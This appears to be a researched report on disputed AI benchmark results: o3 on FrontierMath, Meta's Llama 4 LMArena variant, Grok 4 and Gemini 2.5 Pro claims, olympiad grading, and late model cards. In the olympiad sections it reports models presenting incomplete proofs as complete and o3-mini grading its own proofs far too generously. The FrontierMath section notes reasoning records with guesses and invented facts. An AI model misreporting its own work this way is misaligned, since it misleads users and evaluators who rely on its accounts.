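The change of model is the best documented of these. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in an April livestream that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and "real-world use cases", so its benchmark results might differ. ARC Prize confirmed that every compute setting of the released o3 was smaller than the one it had tested. But the change is probably not the main reason for the gap on FrontierMath. The preview already had a lower score of about 10% in December, so it seems to have done no better than the released model when OpenAI ran it with less compute.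 The gap was even larger for o3-mini, although OpenAI published its score on the day it was released.

The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI used 290 problems from a February 2025 version of the benchmark, while OpenAI's results may come from a November 2024 version with 180. If the 110 or so extra problems were harder, the same model would score lower on the larger set. The largest possible effect can be calculated by assuming that all 180 problems stayed in the later version, which had 300 problems before Epoch AI made ten public and set them aside.

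- For o3, 25% of 180 is 45 problems. Suppose that all ten of the public problems were among those 45 and that o3 could not solve a single new one. It would then have solved 35 of the 290, or 12%.
- For o3-mini, 32% of 180 is about 58 problems. On the same assumptions it would have solved 48 of the 290, or 17%, and Epoch AI measured 11%.

Even a very unlucky choice of problems would not lower o3-mini's score to Epoch AI's figure. It would bring o3's score close to Epoch AI's figure for that model, but OpenAI's own lower score in December is evidence that the gap existed before Epoch AI enlarged the benchmark.

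The remaining possible explanations are the scaffold and the computing. OpenAI certainly used its own scaffold for o3-mini. Epoch AI received 29 of the model's reasoning records from that run but not the code or tools behind them. The Python tool alone cannot explain the difference, because Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python. Scaffolds can matter a lot on another test, SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI announced o3-mini, it reported that the model solved 39% of the tasks with Agentless, an open-source scaffold, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools.

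The strongest evidence about computing is Chen's own description of the settings as "aggressive." The ARC-AGI-1 runs suggest what that could mean at OpenAI that month. The preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the cheaper run and about 57 million in the expensive one. Epoch AI's scaffold allowed 100,000 tokens per FrontierMath problem until November 2025, when Epoch raised the limit tenfold because newer models kept reaching it.

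A higher token limit does not always raise the score much, though. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% with the old limit and 29% with one ten times as high. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the score rose further, from 29% to 46%. That is about 1.6 times as high, whereas OpenAI's score for o3 was 2.5 times Epoch AI's. The comparison is loose because GPT-5 was a stronger model with fewer unsolved problems left to gain, but it suggests that o3's extra computing did not raise its score through repeated attempts alone.

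The most likely explanation is therefore a scaffold that made good use of a lot of computing. The effects of the two are hard to separate because the scaffold determines how a model uses its tokens. Epoch AI's 10% was the more useful figure for anyone deciding whether to use o3 in April 2025, since the 25% was closer to an early look at what OpenAI could achieve with its technology when cost hardly mattered.

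Fourteen mathematicians read the 29 records for Epoch AI. Thirteen of the attempts had reached the right answer. Most of these used sound reasoning, but in a substantial minority the model had partly guessed. In one case it formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. About three quarters of the 29 records contained invented or misremembered facts. FrontierMath marks only the final answer, so a correct guess counts as much as a proof in both OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's.

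### OpenAI's access to the problems

When OpenAI presented o3, few people knew that the company had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

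Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got an answer only shortly before the o3 presentation. The Decoder found the disclosure in a footnote to the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, which was dated the same day as the presentation. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, many without knowing that OpenAI was involved, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. By late January, Fortune (2025) wrote of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

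Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said it should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a withheld set of problems, which it was still putting together in January.

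A company that has promised not to train on a test's problems can still gain an advantage if it can run the test whenever it likes, because it can compare many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Other developers could not do this with FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's April result did not settle the question, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in it. The problems were "private" only in that they were not on the internet. Still, there is some evidence that OpenAI's access did not produce the 25%. A model that had memorised the answers would not have needed aggressive settings to reproduce them, but the preview scored only about 10% without those settings.

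Later results also suggest that OpenAI did not train on the FrontierMath problems it had. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and published two of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the other 48, while Epoch AI withholds 20. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from later that year, solved eight of the 48 at least once, including five of the withheld problems. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI had. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, GPT-5 Pro should have solved a larger share of those. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because eight problems are very few and GPT-5 Pro is not o3.

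### Errors in 42% of the problems

FrontierMath had a second weakness, errors in its problems, which affected every model's score. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Epoch AI then reported, in a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

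The final count was higher still. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed similar. This is expected, since a wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked as failures for every model.

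OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10% were therefore both probably too low. A rough upper estimate comes from assuming that correct answers to flawed problems scored no points, and that o3 would have solved the flawed problems as often as the sound ones. In Tiers 1–3, the part of the benchmark that existed when o3 came out, 172 of the 300 problems (57%) were sound. Dividing by 0.57 raises OpenAI's score to about 44% and Epoch AI's to about 17%. The real corrections are likely to be smaller, because some flawed problems may have been solvable as they stood.

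One score is still 2.5 times the other in this calculation, so the errors do not explain the disagreement. They could explain it only if they were concentrated in the problems that Epoch AI used and OpenAI did not. The earlier calculation already covers the extreme case, in which o3 solves none of those problems.

The errors change the meaning of some of Epoch AI's other findings. In October 2025, Epoch AI combined its runs of all models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that even unlimited runs would leave those models below 70%. Almost exactly 57% of the problems later proved to be sound. That may be a coincidence, but errors in the test could explain much of what looked like a limit on the models' abilities.

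Epoch AI does not appear to have rescored o3. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch AI's announcement of new scores for "a selection of notable models", which mentions recent Claude Opus models but not o3. Epoch AI could still run the released o3 on the corrected problems if OpenAI kept it available. The December figure would be harder to correct. If only the answer key was wrong, OpenAI could regrade its stored answers, as Epoch AI did for several versions of GPT-5.2 after finding a fault in its grader in January 2026. If the question was wrong, OpenAI would have to run the preview again, because no one else has it.

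### FrontierMath since the correction

The best models now solve most of the problems in the corrected benchmark. When Epoch AI released it in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores on both parts, 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Epoch AI has since turned to problems that no mathematician had solved when it chose them, so there are no solutions for a funder to see in advance. It sells access to the programs that check answers to its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, and promises everyone the same terms. A newer Epoch AI benchmark uses unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. People or AI systems have solved 17 of them since the benchmark began. In its official runs, Epoch AI lets a model try each problem once and stops the attempt after $300 or 72 hours of work.

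## Llama 4: a leaderboard score from a version the public did not get

Eleven days before OpenAI released o3, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and did about as well as DeepSeek's newest V3 in reasoning and programming. It also advertised a rating of 1417 on the voting site LMArena, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But that rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that Meta did not release.

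LMArena's visitors cast the votes, so the rating was an independent measurement. But as with o3's December score on ARC-AGI-1, outsiders had measured a different model from the one the public got.

### How votes become a rating

To turn visitors' votes into a ranking, LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model a single rating. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

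p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, and p is the share of votes that A should win against B. If the ratings are equal, p is one half. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so p is 1 / 1.56, or about 64%. If A is 400 points ahead, p is about 91%.

The site does not need votes on every pair of models. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the formula puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess rating system, which uses the same curve but updates ratings game by game.

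### The first week

Meta released the models on Saturday 5 April 2025. That weekend, users noticed that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions. This was because the LMArena version was, according to Meta's fine print, "optimized for conversationality". Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) called the arena version's character "juvenile" and the public model "quite smart".

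On 7 April, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to test the downloadable version.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in the comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. In LMArena's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, so presentation explained some, but not all, of its success.

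By 12 April the public version of Maverick had its own rank, 32nd, so the testing delay for Meta's leaderboard claim was at most seven days. Meta's most prominent result therefore did not apply to the public version, but ranking 32nd does not make it a bad model. Ranks can exaggerate differences because many models have nearly the same rating. The Decoder pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

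LMArena was also partly responsible. Its rules did not explicitly forbid developers from testing custom versions, but LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had promised to list only models that outsiders could use. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because the model behind it was unavailable.

### Meta's denial and LeCun's remark

Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* describes a more serious accusation, from an anonymous poster who claimed to have resigned from Meta after managers suggested mixing benchmark test sets into Llama 4's training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed users' reports of uneven quality to hosting services that were still setting up the models.

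Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the episode in a Financial Times interview while preparing to leave the company. Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which suggests that LMArena may not have been the only case. But LeCun was not closely involved. He had done almost nothing on Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His remark also does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing a different model for each test is not the same as training on the test questions.

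The episode still affected Meta's reputation a year later. When Meta published scores for its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of Llama 4 and said the new results still had to hold up in independent tests.

### The standard tests, and a tester's mistake

Outsiders were quicker to test the public models on ordinary benchmarks. By 7 April Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had scored Maverick and Scout on its Intelligence Index, which combines seven tests. Maverick got 49 points and Scout 36, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek's March version of V3.

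Some of these first results were wrong. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". By 9 April it had changed that rule, and Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43 while Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. The change affected two of the seven tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. If all seven count equally, Scout must have gained a combined 49 points on those two, an average of about 25 each, so Artificial Analysis had marked a large share of its correct answers as wrong. Maverick presumably used the expected format more often.

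After the correction, Maverick was level with GPT-4o on the index and three points behind DeepSeek's model. Meta had claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and achieved results comparable to DeepSeek's, so its claims look somewhat generous but close to accurate. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 it tracked at the time of release, on a different combined index.

The results for long documents were much worse. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. Its launch post supported this with a test of finding a planted detail in a long text and a measure of how well the model predicted code over 10 million tokens. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tested whether models could follow characters and events through a long narrative. With 120,000 tokens of text, Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly and Scout 15.6%, while Gemini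 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly. Faulty hosting may have lowered these early scores. Interconnects suspected it had affected some of the stranger results that week. Meta's two results do not conflict with Fiction.live's, because a model can find one detail or predict code well without being able to follow a long story.

Meta reported that a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody outside Meta could check this because the model was still in training.

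### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised LMArena more broadly. The researchers analysed two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site.

Singh and colleagues also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 to see which unreleased models developers were testing under code names. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. A developer could test many variants, see the ratings privately and publish only the best one. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

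LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the count of 27. It said that LMArena's policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that large companies submit more models because they make more.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the site's data. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only open weights (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

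Training on LMArena data can help a model do well on similar questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

### How much picking the best can add

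Suppose a developer submits n variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of R. Each measured rating differs from R by random noise with a standard error of s. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected rating of the highest scorer is:

E(best) = R + s × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw and grows slowly as n increases.

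For a model that wins about half of 3,000 votes, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.25 / 3,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even score, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, so s is about 6.3. With fewer votes, s is larger. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, each uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, s was about 11.

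| Equally good variants | m(n) | Expected gain, s = 6.3 | Expected gain, s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

With 27 equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, luck alone would add about 13 points to the top score, enough to predict 52 wins in 100 against an equal opponent. In its own simulation, LMArena found a similar gain of about 11 points for 50 variants. Such a small gain can still change a model's rank. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

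Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures are inconsistent, because by the formula above the first would require a 65-point spread between ratings and the second a 27-point spread. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation's result depended entirely on the spread the researchers chose.

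But real variants differ in quality. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and s is 6.3, the measured ratings would have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The best measured rating would then be about 42 points above average, with about 38 of those points reflecting a real advantage with voters and four due to luck.

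LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that new votes remove the effect of luck on a variant's rating. Both arguments assume that the developer releases the variant that won. Meta released a different one, so further votes for the experimental version could not have made its rating apply to the public Maverick. Voters' preferences are also a narrow measure of which model is best if a variant gains votes through emojis and formatting.

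### The site's rules since Llama 4

In a policy of 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) said it would mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The mark would stay until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) shows that in September the site extended this warning, now worded "preliminary", to every model it had tested anonymously before release. In December it renamed an xAI entry from "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to make clear which variant it had ranked.

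The site, now called Arena, also has a rule against what happened with Llama 4. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), a developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena also reports a range of possible ranks for each model alongside its exact rank, so readers can see when two models are too close to separate.

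Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting private testing, for example to three variants at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Arena's latest rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers privately test several variants before release, with no fixed limit, and withdraw an unreleased model before its rating has settled.

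## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: capability tests in days, safety documents in weeks

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one model ranked above Meta's experimental Maverick on LMArena, came out on 25 March 2025. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Customers could use each model on the day it was announced, and outsiders had some test results within days, but the companies took weeks or months to publish documents about their safety tests.

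### Google's claims for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), said Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena "by a significant margin" and solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified. It also reported that the model, without tools such as web search, scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote on more than 100 subjects. Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shattering Records on Humanity’s Last Exam* lists two more launch scores, 84% on GPQA Diamond and 86.7% on AIME 2025.

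For the mathematics and science tests, Google said it had not used majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts. The programming score came from a "custom agent setup", but *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* noted that Google gave no details of it. Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* gives later programming scores of 59.6% for a single attempt at each task and 67.2% for multiple attempts. The launch score falls between the two, so readers cannot tell whether the model got better or worse at programming after March.

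The name Gemini 2.5 Pro also covered several models. Google released new versions in May and June, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro latest preview* reports a 24-point gain on LMArena for the June version. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 18.8% at launch to 21.6% in the later table.

### Grok 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) called Grok 4 "the most intelligent model in the world". Its main evidence was a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, the first above 50%. That score belonged to Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several agents work on a question in parallel and then compare their findings. Heavy came with a subscription costing $300 a month.

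Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives the scores for more restricted settings. Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* adds the scores that two rival models achieved with tools.

| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | No tools | 18.8% |
| Grok 4 | No tools | 25.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | Tools | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools | 26.9% |
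| Grok 4 | Tools | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Tools and several agents | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Tools and several agents, text-only questions | 50.7% |

Half of the 50.7% came from how the test was run. Tools for running code and searching the web added 13 points to Grok 4's score, using several agents added six, and leaving out image questions added another six. Without tools, Grok 4 scored seven points above Gemini's launch score and four above its later one.

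Grok 4's lead was larger when both models had tools. xAI had trained Grok 4 to use them, so the larger lead may be a real advantage for customers. But a model that can search the web may find an answer instead of working it out. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, Heavy often found published solutions to mathematics problems that the evaluator wanted it to solve alone.

xAI presented the results in a livestream. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, could not find a written version the next day and was unsure whether the scores were for Grok 4 or Heavy.

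### ARC Prize's score for Grok 4

In its launch post, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly double Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. ARC Prize had tested the model on puzzles that xAI could not see, according to Scientific American. This claim therefore had outside support at launch, so there was no delay in testing it.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the 120 "semi-private" puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. The foundation does not publish them, but it has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model, so they could leak. It keeps a separate set of 120 puzzles that it never sends to commercial services. Grok 4's score amounts to about 19 puzzles out of 120, and Opus 4's to about ten.

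ARC Prize also publishes what each test costs. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* compares Grok 4 with the model OpenAI released a month later:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 68% | About $1 | About 16% | $2–4 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 65.7% | $0.51 | 9.9% | $0.73 |

Grok 4 kept its lead, but at two to five times the price.

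### Testing models on new contest questions

ARC Prize prevents contamination by keeping its questions secret. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, instead uses questions too new to be in a model's training data. It takes problems from mathematics contests and runs models on them between a few hours and a few days after a contest ends (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). Anyone can then see the questions, the models' answers and the grading.

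MathArena gives each model four tries at every question, using the settings its developer recommends. For contests with short answers, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. A second AI model checks the program's result, and a person looks at any case where the two differ.

Balunovic and colleagues also found evidence that older contests had become unreliable as tests. They compared models with human contestants on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to account for any difference in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 questions than the human results would predict, probably because those questions were in their training data. DeepSeek and OpenAI had used AIME 2024, among other tests, to promote R1 and o3.

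New contest questions protect against contamination only when the contest takes place after the model's release. AIME 2025 was in February, before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and well before xAI released Grok 4, and MathArena marks results from models released after the contest with a warning. Problems similar to eight of the 30 AIME problems were also online before the contest, although these were mostly the easier ones.

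| Short-answer contest, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| HMMT | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| BRUMO | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| CMIMC | 58.1% | 83.1% |
| Average | 79.5% | 90.4% |

MathArena scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.5% on AIME, less than a point above Google's launch score of 86.7%. With 30 questions and four tries at each, the standard error is about three points, so the difference is within the margin of error.

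xAI claimed that Grok 4 Heavy scored 100% on AIME 2025. MathArena could not test Heavy because xAI offered it only through its website and app, not through an API. xAI also reported that Grok 4 scored higher on AIME and HMMT when it could run Python. Epoch AI objected that both contests are meant for people working by hand. One AIME problem asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that sum to a multiple of 2,187. A person has to find a pattern, but a short program can check all 387 million triples.

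xAI had paid Epoch AI for this review. Epoch AI kept editorial control and called some of xAI's launch charts misleading, though it agreed that Grok 4 was the best model on short-answer contests. On Epoch AI's combined score for three of them, Grok 4 got 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each got 85%.

### The US olympiad: proofs instead of answers

The models did much worse when they had to write proofs. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems worth seven points each. A correct final answer earns little by itself. On the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has the same format, it is worth at most one point without a proof, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*

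For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues began testing models within hours of the release of the 2025 problems. They recruited four judges who had been on national IMO teams or reached the final stage of selection. Two judges graded each solution independently.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%, and earned nearly all of them on the two easiest problems. Grok 3, xAI's model at the time, averaged two points. The May update of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points. Gemini was added to the test after the first round of grading, so its solutions were not fully anonymous to the judges.

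The models almost always presented their proofs as complete, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models were also poor graders. When Petrov and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to mark the proofs, it gave Gemini 19.6 points instead of 10.3, and it gave its own proofs 19.5 instead of 0.9.

In July xAI claimed that Grok 4 Heavy scored 61.9% on the same olympiad, or 26 of 42 points. xAI graded the proofs itself. It told Epoch AI that Heavy reliably solved three problems, worth 21 points in total, and sometimes earned five or six points on each of the two hardest.

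Epoch AI's reviewer read xAI's top-rated solutions to those two problems and found a serious mistake in each. One problem is to share whole cupcakes among people with different tastes, but Heavy's proof works only if the cupcakes can be cut. Without any points for the two hardest problems, Heavy's score would be 50%, which would still be twice Gemini's score if xAI graded the other three problems correctly.

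### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO took place in mid-July, after both models were released, so neither could have trained on its problems. MathArena also gave the models more help than it had on the USAMO. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the human judges saw only the winner. With six problems and four answers to each, that meant 768 proofs per model. One judge who looked at some of the losing proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

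Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models then available, with 13.3 points, or 32%. OpenAI's o3 got seven points and Grok 4 got five. A bronze medal required 19. One run through the six problems cost about $108 for Gemini and $132 for Grok 4.

Many of Grok 4's proofs gave only a final answer. xAI found that a short prompt it had used in training led the model to write much longer answers, and MathArena reran the test with that prompt. Grok 4's score rose from 12% to 21%, still well below Gemini's, and it never got more than three out of seven points on any attempt. The original score therefore understated Grok 4's best performance, but it was a fair indication of what users would get without xAI's prompt.

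### Two gold medals for unreleased models

Within days, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points on the same IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. The public could not run either model.

| System | Public could run it | Grader | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | No | Three former IMO medallists | 35 |
| Advanced Gemini Deep Think | No | IMO coordinators | 35 |
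| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | MathArena | 13.3 |
| Grok 4 with xAI's prompt | Yes | MathArena | About 9 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | MathArena | 5 |

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, two days before Google. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. OpenAI's three graders marked each proof independently and then had to agree on a score, according to a company statement that Willison reproduced. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model worked under contest rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access.

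The IMO officially confirmed Google's answers but did not check its "system, processes, or underlying model", as Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. They also say that Google gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO problems.

Mathematicians could read both sets of proofs and check OpenAI's grading as well as Google's. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the five solutions from each company as having no logical gaps. Outsiders had to trust the companies about everything else, including how much computing power the models used and whether they kept to the time limit.

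Epoch AI also thought the medals gave little information about progress, because the 2025 problems were unusual. The coach of the US team rates problems on a difficulty scale where the hardest are about 50. The five problems that both models solved rated 25 or less, and the sixth rated 50. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May. Epoch AI was impressed, however, by the models' reliability, since each had only one chance to submit an answer.

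The test set-up may also explain much of the gap between 35 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.3. Lin Yang, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have got gold-medal performance from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro with only prompts and a scaffold. Epoch AI found this plausible but noted that nobody had independently verified it.

### METR's time horizons

METR tested both models in the summer of 2025. Grok 4's 50% time horizon was about one hour and 50 minutes, the longest METR had measured at that point. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 39 minutes.

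These results reverse the order of the IMO scores. Gemini did best on the olympiad proofs, followed by o3 and then Grok 4. On METR's software tasks, Grok 4 came first, o3 was next at 92 minutes, and Gemini was far behind. Skill at proofs evidently didn't help much with long programming tasks.

Google's launch claims do not conflict with METR's result, since Google did not claim first place on SWE-bench Verified. METR tested a version from June, so anyone who wanted an independent measure of Gemini's ability to work on long tasks had to wait at least 68 days after the first public release.

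### The late model cards

A model card, also called a system card or model report, describes a developer's own tests of a model, including tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic published the cards for o3 and Claude 4 the day they released each model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety document, on the grounds that this version was experimental. About three weeks later, in mid-April, it published a short model card with little detail on tests for dangerous abilities. A fuller report is dated 27 June, 94 days after the release. By then Google had twice replaced the March version.

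In late August, about 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking openness commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

xAI took longer than Google to publish a first card. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, written soon after the launch, reported that xAI had published neither a card nor an account of how it built the model. The card came out in August, about six weeks after customers got access. ARC Prize's puzzle score had been available on the first day, but users had no comparable information about whether Grok 4 could help someone make a weapon.

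### What the model reports left out

A report published quickly can still leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and Righetti work at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The paper covers only question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It checks each test against a list of 28 details that outside experts would need to judge it, though not every detail applied to every test.

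Google's report did worst. Its best-documented test at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in Anthropic's report. In OpenAI's report on o3, one test met 11 of 20 and another met eight of 22. The three reports Reed and colleagues picked were among the most detailed available.

Google compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and scored close to them on the other three. But on a test of virology laboratory skills, the experts had answered a harder version of the questions, so that comparison favours the model.

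The test format in OpenAI's report hid o3's improvement over the older o1 at solving laboratory problems. On the same virology test, OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. When it tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

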